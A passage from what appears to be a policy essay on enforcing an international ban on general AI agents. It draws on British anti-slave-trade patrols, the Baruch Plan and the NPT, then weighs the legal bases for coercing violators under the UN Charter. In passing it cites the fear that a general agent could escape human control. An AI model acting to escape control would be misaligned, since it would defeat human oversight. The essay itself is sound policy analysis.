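| Who was exempt? | States whose treaties still allowed some trade | The United States, until controls were working | Five nuclear powers |
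| What ended it? | The last large importer closed its market | The Soviet test of August 1949 | It is still in force |

### Britain against the slave trade

Britain had more to lose from abolishing the slave trade than any other country. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805. British colonies, which relied on slave labour, grew 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless abolished the British trade in 1807, and abolitionists expected other countries to follow. Most did not, so Britain set out to stop their trade.

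During the Napoleonic Wars, the British navy had a legal pretext for searching foreign ships, since a country at war could search neutral vessels. *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (Helfman 2006) describes how the British court at Freetown stretched this power. Under its chief judge, Robert Thorpe, the court condemned ships from friendly countries that still allowed the slave trade. The navy and privateers brought in more than 200 Spanish ships. Captors earned a bounty for the captives they delivered, and some took whatever else they found. One expedition to Spanish settlements on the African coast returned with three ships, their captives, and ivory, cotton and other goods worth over £10,000. Owners in Havana sometimes learned of a seizure only after the deadline for appeal had passed.

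Spain protested the seizure of its slave ships. In 1815 a British admiralty judge advised the government that no English court had ever endorsed seizing genuinely Spanish ones. Britain paid £400,000 to Spain and £300,000 to Portugal in compensation, under treaties that also limited their slave trades. Bounties had given Britain's agents a reason to find too many violations, and Britain corrected the problem only after a diplomatic crisis.

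Peace removed the pretext for the searches. In March 1816 the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* stopped the French ship *Le Louis* off West Africa. The French crew resisted, killing eight of the British and wounding twelve. Three of the French also died, according to *Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies*, a research project on nineteenth-century security. The Freetown court condemned the ship, and its owners appealed to London.

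In the High Court of Admiralty case *Le Louis*, the Crown argued that the ship's owners had to prove that French law still allowed the slave trade, because France had promised by treaty to end it. An earlier decision had already put this burden on slave traders. To show that the ship was meant for slaving, the Crown's lawyers pointed to its large stores of water and beans, its irons and its platforms.

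Sir William Scott ruled for the owners on 15 December 1817. He held that all states have an equal right to sail the high seas, and that Britain could not search another country's ships in peacetime without that country's consent. He warned against "a moral crusade of converting other nations by acts of unlawful force". The foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, tried to have slave traders treated as pirates, whom any navy could stop, but other governments did not agree.

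The ruling is some of the best historical evidence for premise 6, that something can restrain the enforcer. No foreign power could have forced the British navy to give up its searches, yet a British judge ruled against it. The restraint was incomplete, because Parliament could pass new laws and later did.

### From search treaties to gunboats

After *Le Louis*, Britain had to obtain search rights from one government at a time. The treaties it wanted let warships of either country stop suspected slavers under the other's flag, and let mixed courts, with judges from both countries, decide what to do with the ships. Brito (2023), in *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, emphasises that diplomats turned naval strength into legal rights against other states, and describes the policy as "legal imperialism". The courts could confiscate a ship and free the captives, and nobody could appeal. But they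 had no power over the captain and crew, and handed them to their own governments.

Each treaty covered only ships flying its signatories' flags, so traders switched to flags that the British navy could not search. They often used the flag of the United States, which had banned slave imports in 1808 but refused to allow British searches until 1862. Some treaties also permitted part of the trade. For years Portuguese ships could lawfully carry captives south of the equator, where most of the traffic went.

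Grandio Moraguez reports, from a database of slave voyages, that naval patrols captured 1,985 slave ships and freed 177,000 people in the sixty years after 1807. Britain made most of these captures, but the figures include those by other navies. *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century*, by Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, calculates that the patrols intercepted fewer than a quarter of slaving voyages and diverted only about 6% of the captives. The 6% would roughly double if only the illegal part of the trade were counted.

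A slave trader who lost everything he had spent on one voyage in four would still break even if each of the other three brought back a third more than it had cost. The crew usually faced punishment only from their own government, so the main penalty was the loss of the ship, and the high price of enslaved labour in Cuba and Brazil could cover that.

Only one in three ships the navy intercepted had captives on board. Britain therefore wanted treaties that let courts condemn a ship for being equipped for the slave trade, without proof that it had carried anyone. MIRI's draft treaty treats oversized training runs the same way. This approach is fair only if the equipment has few innocent uses, and computer chips have many more innocent uses than shackles do.

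Britain also increased its patrols off West Africa. It kept an average of fewer than ten ships on station before 1835, about 15 from 1835 to 1843, and about 30 from 1844 until the early 1850s. Yet according to Kaufmann and Pape, traders shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. Exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year in the late 1840s, close to the highest level ever. Britain contributed to this rise in 1846, when Parliament removed the extra duty on foreign sugar, which raised demand for enslaved workers in Brazil and Cuba.

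The slave trade shrank when the importing countries closed their markets, and Britain pushed most of them to do so. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and by 1842 Portugal had signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. When Brazil announced in 1845 that it would withdraw from its agreement with Britain, Parliament passed what became known as the Aberdeen Act. *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010) describes how the government told warships to seize every Brazilian slave ship and British courts to judge them. The government claimed to be using rights that Brazil had already granted by treaty, which preserved "at least the façade of legality".

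In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil banned further slave imports that September. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic trade. Brazil's foreign minister told Britain that his government had already been committed to abolition, although his party had defended the trade during the years of smuggling. The timing suggests that force mattered, but it does not show how long Brazil would have taken without it.

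Britain treated stronger countries differently. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but British inspections angered the French so much that Britain had to suspend the agreement in 1845. Britain also claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, and backed down after fierce opposition. In 1858 it withdrew from Cuban waters when American anger raised fears that the United States might seize the island. Cuba banned slave imports in 1867. Britain had the strongest navy in the world and could coerce Portugal and Brazil, but it had to bargain with France and the United States. This counts against premise 3 in the cases that matter most for AI.

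The special powers against Brazil outlasted their purpose. Brazil asked for their repeal as early as 1850, but Parliament did not repeal the act that granted them until 19 April 1869, according to its text in *Legislation on the slave trade*.

### Why Britain kept paying

About 5,000 British people died in the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, most of them from disease. The campaign also strained relations with France. Kaufmann and Pape argue that this strain pushed Britain into an alliance with Russia that it would rather have avoided, and that the alliance helped cause the Crimean War by making the tsar overconfident.

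They estimate the economic cost at about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, though the separate losses they list add up to slightly more. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Warships, diplomacy and courts accounted for only 0.05% of national income a year. The rest, about 35 times as much, came mostly from giving up the slave trade and then slavery itself, through lost business, more expensive sugar and compensation for slave owners.

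An enforcer of the AI ban could face a similar imbalance, since its inspectors and sensors might cost little compared with the value of the general agents it would have to give up. In the previous section's example, that sacrifice was enough to make the enforcer better off not acting. Judging by Britain's accounts, the sacrifice could be even larger.

Hegemonic stability theory does not explain why Britain accepted these losses. Its West African bases had almost no other use, and its trade with Africa did not grow as a result. Kaufmann and Pape trace the policy to Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England who saw slavery as part of the corruption of English society, for which God would punish the country. After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, while the two main parties were separated by 4% to 16% of the vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857. Governments of both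 parties found it safer to continue the campaign than to offend them. In 1841 a government fell after it tried to cut the duty on sugar grown by enslaved people.

Kaufmann and Pape also doubt that cooperation always makes a state more willing to bear a burden. When several countries share one, each asks whether it is doing more than its share. When Britain acted alone, its supporters could present the campaign as a matter of national pride. In Olson's account, by contrast, free riding by others makes a contributor less likely to continue.

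The British case shows that a dominant state can bear the cost in premise 4 for decades, but it gives little reason to expect that one will. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain because it was the most expensive example they could find, and they considered it the only clear one. The motive for an AI ban would also be different. The slave trade did not endanger the British public, whereas supporters of the ban think a general agent could kill everyone, including the enforcer's own citizens. A government that believed this would not need pressure from a religious movement to act, as Britain did.

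The people the campaign freed did not always gain much freedom. Thorpe complained that the law gave Britain "slaves without purchase", because colonial officials placed freed Africans in long compulsory service. Domingues da Silva and colleagues conclude that those who settled in or around Freetown came closest to the lives they wanted, while those sent to the Americas fared much like people still enslaved there. French and American observers suspected that the patrols were a cover for controlling the seas. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* takes the campaign as a reason to use force sparingly and look harder for other methods.

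### Four years with the only bomb

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to put the technology beyond every government's reach. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, wrote the first version. They doubted that inspections alone would work, because a government could use the same mines and reactors for electricity or for bombs. They proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous step, starting with uranium mines. Any government that carried out one of these steps by itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed, and other countries would have time to respond before it had a bomb.

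Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, added a call for swift punishment of violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union by proposing the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and then discuss controls. The Soviet government also objected that the authority would interfere in its economy, that the United States and its friends would command a majority, and that it needed the veto to protect itself against that majority. On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote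 had no effect, because the plan needed Soviet consent.

The two sides disagreed about who would be vulnerable during the transition. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a state cannot convince others that it won't exploit a future advantage. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945.

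The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested using the monopoly more forcefully. In the October 1946 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he argued that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to accept an international government with control of atomic weapons, even at the risk of war. He expected Stalin to give way. If Stalin refused, Russell thought a war then would be less terrible than a later one in which both sides had the bomb. He confirmed in a 1959 BBC interview that he had held this view.

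American governments never made the threat, for military as well as moral reasons. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In April 1950, when the stock was much larger, the policy paper NSC-68 still judged that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet government surrender. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

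Russell's argument assumed that a war between two nuclear powers was nearly certain unless one government controlled the weapons. There has been no such war in more than seventy-five years, although there have been close calls. A government that had followed his advice might have started a catastrophic war to prevent one that has not happened. Supporters of an AI ban can answer that a general agent acts by itself, while someone has to launch a nuclear weapon. That difference would matter if they are right about the technology, but Russell also thought the danger was too clear to wait.

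The American nuclear monopoly ended much sooner than US intelligence expected. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, on 20 September, the CIA had not yet taken the news into account and repeated its estimate that the Soviets could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953.

However, the United States detected the test within days, when one of its aircraft collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific on 3 September. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The United States could reliably detect the explosion but could not tell how far the project had got while there was still time to stop it. An enforcer that relied on noticing a working general agent would have the same problem.

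Controlling the raw material failed too. During and after the war, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore with British help. The Soviet Union mined poorer ore in Central Asia and Soviet-occupied Europe, and spies in the American project gave it the design of a bomb. Export controls on AI chips rely on a similar bottleneck. They may last longer because chips are much harder to make than ore is to find, but a determined great power has found substitutes for a scarce input before.

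The United States never tried to enforce its plan, so the case cannot show whether threats would have worked. It does count against premise 4, because the United States was unwilling to coerce its main rival, and against premise 7, because it misjudged how long its advantage would last.

### The unequal bargain since 1968

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Enforcement was not the only reason, since the cost of the weapons and protection by allies also led countries to abstain. Still, nuclear nonproliferation is the closest thing to a lasting global ban on a dangerous technology.

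The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two groups. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a device before 1967, may keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and lets the IAEA check its nuclear material. In return, it may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India regarded the treaty as discriminatory and refused to sign, and Israel and Pakistan also stayed out. Most other governments accepted the inequality, partly because the treaty bound their neighbours too.

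The NPT suggests that a ban on general AI agents could survive exempting its enforcer, if other states get something for accepting the exemption. But the five nuclear states that the NPT exempts had their weapons before the treaty existed. An enforcer that built general agents after banning them would be asking other states to accept much more.

Inspections mainly covered the material that governments declared, so a government could still run a secret programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site that the IAEA had visited regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them collect samples that can reveal undeclared work, but governments choose whether to accept it.

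The historian Francis Gavin argued in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a central aim of American strategy throughout the Cold War, alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening the world economy. The United States used treaties, security guarantees, export controls, sanctions and threats, against friends as well as enemies. In 1976 South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent fuel, after American officials warned that the plan was endangering the alliance. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor at the centre of its programme.

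Both countries depended on the United States for their defence, which gave it leverage that satellites could not provide. The political scientist Nicholas Miller made a related argument in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). American sanctions appear to have a poor record, he argued, because scholars look at the countries that were punished, which mostly had little to lose. The threat of sanctions works best on countries that depend on American trade and aid, and these often give in or never start a programme, so they are never sanctioned. In Miller's account, the threat became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws requiring the government to cut off aid.

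Miller's argument is hard to test, because a government that never started a programme may have had no interest in one. If it is right, the threat should fail against a country with almost no American ties to lose, such as North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States also sometimes put other aims first. It resumed aid to Pakistan in the 1980s, despite Pakistan's nuclear programme, because it needed help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

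Great powers were again the hardest cases. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied an attack, but President Johnson did not order one, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Before the test, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, a wider gap than superior narrow AI would probably give anyone.

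In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the nonproliferation regime worked because the two superpowers colluded. Each gained if the other's allies had no nuclear weapons, and each could control its own allies. Together they could also press countries outside both alliances. An episode from August 1977 fits this account. Soviet satellite images showed that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington, which had more influence over South Africa. The United States and its European allies applied pressure, and South Africa did not carry out the test. It went on to build six bombs in secret and later dismantled them.

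This undercuts the idea that one dominant state did the enforcing. The United States was stronger overall, but it could not have policed the Soviet side alone, and one of the most useful warnings came from a rival's satellite. For a ban on AI, the corresponding pair would be the United States and China. Each would have to believe that it was safer if neither side's partners had general agents. A ban on general agents would also require both countries to give up the technology themselves, whereas the nuclear treaty let the two superpowers keep their weapons.

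### What changes when the target is software

Nuclear weapons and the slave trade both left physical evidence. A slave ship had to load hundreds of people, cross an ocean and land them where officials could see. Enriching uranium takes large machines and special materials, and inspectors can find traces on a swab from a wall. They can also weigh the uranium in a store and, if some is missing, look for it elsewhere. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Chips are easier to count, but counting them does not reveal an agent built from a downloaded model. Even with physical evidence to look for, Britain's patrols missed most slave ships and the IAEA missed Iraq's nuclear programme.

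The enforcers also had much more than better tools. Britain had the largest navy and a trading empire. The United States had the world's largest economy, and its allies depended on its troops. Britain succeeded in Brazil by sending warships into harbours, and the United States succeeded in South Korea and Taiwan by threatening to withdraw protection. The United States achieved the least when its special advantage was a single technology, the atomic bomb. It failed to win Soviet agreement even though it was also the richest country in the world, which is discouraging for an enforcer whose only advantage is better narrow AI.

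General AI agents could be both profitable and militarily useful, a combination mostly absent from the earlier cases. Slave trading was profitable for private merchants but did not threaten the security of great powers, while nuclear weapons affected security but no private company could make money by selling them to the public. An enforcer of a ban on general agents would therefore face companies that wanted to evade it and governments that wanted to help them.

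The earlier enforcers also had time to fail. Britain failed to stop the slave trade for forty years before it succeeded, and the people on the ships suffered terribly in the meantime. The NPT has survived the emergence of several new nuclear states. If a single general agent could escape human control, as supporters of the ban fear, an enforcer would not have decades to improve its methods. If general agents are dangerous only in large numbers or in the wrong hands, an imperfect ban could still be useful, and the older cases become more relevant.

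An enforcer might not learn that the ban was failing. British officials could count the enslaved people landed in Cuba and Brazil, and an American aircraft could collect dust from a Soviet nuclear test. But a government that secretly built a general agent could keep it inside a military network and use it to improve its other software, and its rivals might see only that the software was getting better.

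## Who could lawfully authorise coercion against a violator?

Sir William Scott's ruling in *Le Louis* left Britain free to enforce its slave-trade ban against its own ships but not against anyone else's. A modern enforcer faces a similar rule in the UN Charter, which nearly every state has joined. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state, and the Charter makes exceptions only for force that the Security Council authorises and for self-defence against an armed attack. A state that claims self-defence has to justify itself to the Council, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that the burden is on that state.

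The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. Miotti's "credible deterrence" and the public warnings that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend would therefore need a legal basis even if no attack followed. Without one, the first half of premise 5, that enforcement would be lawful, is false for the strongest measures.

### What a treaty can authorise

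A state can agree to inspections, penalties and even the use of force on its own territory. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, as set out in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contains detailed enforcement clauses. They call it an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law. Its limits on training match those of Scher and colleagues, but instead of their two-member council it has a 15-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. The council decides most matters by majority and no member has a veto, so it could order an inspection in China or the United States over that government's objection.

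The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council orders a challenge inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. But the host must approve the inspectors, and the Council may order only 20 such inspections a year in any one country unless it raises the limit. If the 105 sites flagged in the earlier example were all in one country, checking them at that rate would take more than five years.

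When the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Any party may also take these actions without asking the Council first if it has credible evidence of a project and the action is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The party must publish its aims and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a party that misused the power.

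Coercion between parties might be lawful, because a state that consents to an action cannot complain that it was illegal. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the draft also allows Protective Actions against states that never joined. The parties' promise not to treat such actions as aggression or retaliate for them does not bind those states, and the parties cannot give one another rights over them. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations also override its other treaties.

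The draft relies on its own claim that the right of self-defence covers preventing superintelligence to justify coercion against outsiders. Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII of the Charter as a precedent for their version of the clause. But under Chapter VII the Security Council decides whether to use force, while their clause leaves that decision to whichever party acts.

Under the draft, a government that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters. After it leaves, it is still subject to Protective Actions. A state can accept duties that outlast its membership, so the chip rule may be binding. It is much less certain that its consent to being bombed also survives its withdrawal.

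### The Security Council

The UN Security Council could provide authority over every state, which a treaty cannot. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it decides whether something is a threat to the peace, and it does not have to wait for an armed attack. It can then demand provisional measures under Article 40, impose sanctions or cut communications under Article 41, and authorise force under Article 42. If it declared unlicensed training of general agents a threat to the peace, an enforcer acting on its mandate would have the clearest legal authority available.

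A Security Council decision to authorise coercion needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Those five include the most likely enforcer and the most likely great-power violator. A permanent member can veto action against itself, because the Charter's rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from voting does not apply to Chapter VII. The political scientist Inis Claude compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, because it stops the Council from acting when great powers are in sharp conflict. He thought this was safer than letting the Council take sides.

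When the permanent members agree, the Security Council can make rules for all states. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) dates this practice to 28 September 2001, when the Council adopted Resolution 1373 on terrorism. *The Security Council as World Legislator?* (Marschik, 2005) explains that earlier measures had applied to particular conflicts, whereas Resolution 1373 created general obligations not tied to any conflict. Costa Rica's representative said it was the first time the Council had legislated for the rest of the international community.

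Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in April 2004, is the closer model for a ban. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, it obliges all states to pass laws against the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every government, whether or not it had joined a treaty, to outlaw private general-agent projects, license large chip clusters and control chip exports.

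Resolution 1540 is aimed at terrorists and other private groups, so a similar resolution on AI agents would not cover governments' own projects. Resolution 1540 also leaves each state to write its own laws and does not authorise anyone to use force against a state that fails to. Critics have complained that it let a few powers legislate for everyone else. The lawyer José Alvarez had already described the Security Council's new role as "hegemonic international law" in 2003, and an enforcer with a permanent seat would face the same charge.

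Better narrow AI tools could help an enforcer persuade the UN Security Council by producing stronger evidence. But in February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Council satellite images and played intercepted calls as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. If an enforcer's evidence came from a secret classifier, the enforcer would have to let sceptical governments examine the classifier or ask them to trust it.

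The Security Council is a long way from authorising coercion over AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that four countries issued a statement on AI there in 2026, which made no claim to govern the technology. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict, describes many international talks on AI and security as still exploratory, concerned with agreeing terms and identifying worries. If a veto blocked the Council, the General Assembly could recommend action under a procedure it adopted in 1950, but its recommendations are not binding.

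### Is a training run an armed attack?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments, including the American one, think it also covers imminent attacks. Lawyers usually judge imminence by a standard from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, answered that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

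Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, described the range of opinion on when a state may use force in self-defence in Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026). On the strictest reading, which many states in the Global South prefer, a state must wait until the attack has happened. Other readings allow it to act against an imminent attack. Some people take "imminent" to mean about to start, while others take it to mean that the attacker intends and is able to strike and that this is the last chance to prevent it. Virtually all states and legal experts reject preventive self-defence against a distant or hypothetical danger.

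A training run fits none of the accepted readings of self-defence well. It uses no weapon, crosses no border and harms no other state while it is under way. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country was not an armed attack. The "last chance" reading fits better, since a finished model is easy to copy and the enforcer might have no later opportunity to act, but it still requires an intent to attack. A government that builds a general agent for profit or prestige has no such intent, and if the agent escaped, as supporters of the ban fear, that government would be among its victims.

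An enforcer could argue self-defence if it had evidence that a hostile government was building a general agent to disable the enforcer's air defences and invade. The law would then treat the agent like any other weapon, and the enforcer would need to prove that the government planned to attack as well as that it was building the agent.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the law was written for deliberate attacks, and that waiting for one makes no sense if a single mistake could kill everyone. The draft treaty on the book's website makes this argument, stating that the scale and speed of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions". But its clause covers much more than the danger it describes. It allows a party to act against anyone who is developing superintelligence or is about to start, and, like Scher and colleagues, the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission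 is trying to develop it. Training DeepSeek-R1 would have met that test. Most lawyers would call force on these grounds preventive rather than pre-emptive.

### How governments judged earlier strikes

The nearest legal precedents are strikes on states suspected of building nuclear weapons. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the Charter, but imposed no sanctions on Israel. The United States voted for the resolution and told the Council that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough to justify attacking it, as quoted in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). A half-trained model is further from being such a capacity than a reactor is.

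In 2007 Israel bombed another suspected reactor, this one in Syria. The strike met little protest, partly because both governments kept quiet about it. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that this silence created no new right. Nobody offered a legal justification for other states to accept, and he does not count silence as evidence that governments think an act lawful.

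In 2002 the Bush administration announced that it might act alone and pre-emptively against serious threats. But when it invaded Iraq in 2003, it argued that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire and that the UN Security Council's earlier authorisation of force therefore still applied. It did not base its legal case on a right to preventive war. Most governments were not persuaded, and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, called the war illegal the following year. The lack of a mandate also cost the United States money. According to Buchanan and Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 war against Iraq, which the Council had approved, whereas the United States was paying more than 80% in the first months after the 2003 invasion.

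In June 2025 Israel defended its attack on Iran as the last chance to keep it from getting a nuclear weapon, and the United States said it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. Only Israel clearly supported the American strikes when the Security Council debated them. Gill judged that both countries' strikes resembled preventive war, since there was no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack and negotiations were continuing. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) adds that the loss of inspections after the strikes makes the claims of necessity even harder to defend, because it increased the risk that Iran would divert its uranium.

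The American case for the war that began on 28 February 2026 was broader. In the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, circulated to the Council, Ambassador Michael Waltz claimed both individual and collective self-defence. He called the war the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict" and said that decades of Iranian conduct had to be considered in judging how imminent the threat was. The State Department's legal adviser repeated the ongoing-conflict argument in an April statement, which Just Security called legally unpersuasive.

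A lawyer who had helped draft such letters replied to Waltz in Just Security that the United States and Iran had not been fighting since the ceasefire of June 2025, so the attack was a new use of force that needed its own justification. If decades of hostility made a threat imminent, the lawyer argued, the United States would have had a continuous right to attack Iran since 1979.

Many governments avoided the legal question. In statements collected in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not taken part, while Canada and Australia supported the United States without giving a legal reason. Russia and China condemned the American and Israeli strikes, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. On 11 March the UN Security Council rejected a Russian draft resolution and adopted one from Bahrain, by 13 votes to none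 with two abstentions, that condemned Iran's retaliation against its neighbours. The adopted text does not mention the United States or Israel, as Common Dreams noted.

A permanent member that breaks the rules to enforce the ban on general AI agents may therefore face no penalty, but its act would still be unlawful. No government in these cases won general acceptance for a right to destroy another state's dangerous technology. Gill thinks such a right is very unlikely to emerge, because the ban on force is a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states can change it only if nearly all of them agree.

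He does accept that states sometimes tolerate unlawful force, and suggests the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps the strike on Syria as examples. In each, a negotiated settlement was almost impossible and the force was no greater than the emergency required. An enforcer might meet that standard if it destroyed one data centre after an offer of inspection had failed, but would not if it also took the opportunity to kill the country's leaders.

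### Coercion without force

Many measures an enforcer would want need no special authority. A state may refuse to sell chips, cut off aid or deny visas unless it has promised otherwise, and trade agreements generally make exceptions for security. States can also agree by treaty to restrict trade with states that don't join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 forbids its parties to trade ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties, and every UN member has since joined. The draft on the book's website would treat chips and chipmaking equipment in much the same way.

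A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty or freezing state assets, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. Under the conditions the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, the target must have broken an obligation, and the response must be proportionate and may not involve force. The Commission left open whether states that are not themselves injured may take countermeasures.

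A state that had joined the ban would break an obligation by training a forbidden model, but an outsider would not, so an enforcer would need to show that the outsider had violated some other duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, partly because they must protect the right to life. In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, law professors Martin and Kelly add the precautionary principle, under which states should reduce a risk of enormous harm even when its probability is uncertain. These arguments might support a duty to take care, but a government that ran its project under its own safety rules could claim to have met that duty.

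Searching foreign ships still depends on consent, as it did in 1817. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States let the cargo go because no rule prevented Yemen from buying it. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which governments promise to search suspicious ships under their own flags and to consider letting others do so. More than 100 states have endorsed it, but China has not. The United States also has boarding agreements with several countries that register many foreign-owned ships. Under its agreement with Liberia, two hours without an answer counts as permission to board.

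Chips would be harder than missiles to intercept at sea, since a few cargo aircraft could carry the servers for a cluster of 10,000 H100s. New law can widen the power to search, but slowly. In 1817, Scott denied Britain the right to board foreign ships suspected of slave trading. The 1958 convention on the high seas gave that right to any warship.

Cyber operations offer the most legal room for coercion. The main guide is the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study by legal experts whom NATO's cyber-defence centre invited to work out how existing law applies. The experts consider a cyber operation a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. They thought Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, was a use of force, and some thought it serious enough to be an armed attack. Overheating a data centre until its chips failed would probably be a use of force too, but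 deleting or quietly corrupting a model probably would not.

The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that the United States could sabotage China's AI development by cyber means without breaching international law's ban on the use of force or, if it chose the method carefully, the rule against intervention. A state breaks the rule against intervention when it coerces another state over matters that state may decide for itself, such as its research policy. Sabotage that the victim never notices is hard to describe as coercion, but it also deters nobody. The Tallinn Manual still treats some intrusions as violations of sovereignty, while the British government denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. Deleting files would therefore be an enforcer's safest legal option, but it is also the kind of sabotage from which a developer with backups could most easily recover.

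### A covert project behind a veto

Suppose that state N's army runs 10,000 H100s in a disused mine. State P, a permanent member of the Security Council, supplied the chips and has promised to protect N. Neither state has joined the ban. The enforcer's satellites and shipping records both point to the mine. The table considers each legal basis for coercion against N.

| Basis | What the enforcer could lawfully do | Where it stops |
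|---|---|---|
| Consent | Enter the mine if N invites it | N's own army runs the project |
| A treaty among other states | Organise a common refusal to sell chips to N | P keeps supplying them |
| Security Council | Ask for inspections, sanctions or force | P vetoes the resolution |
| General Assembly | Ask for a recommendation | Nobody has to follow it |
| Self-defence | Strike if N is about to attack | There is no sign of a planned attack |
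| Countermeasures | Suspend obligations it owes to N | N has not clearly broken a duty |
| Interdiction | Search ships whose flag states agree | P sends the chips under its own flag |
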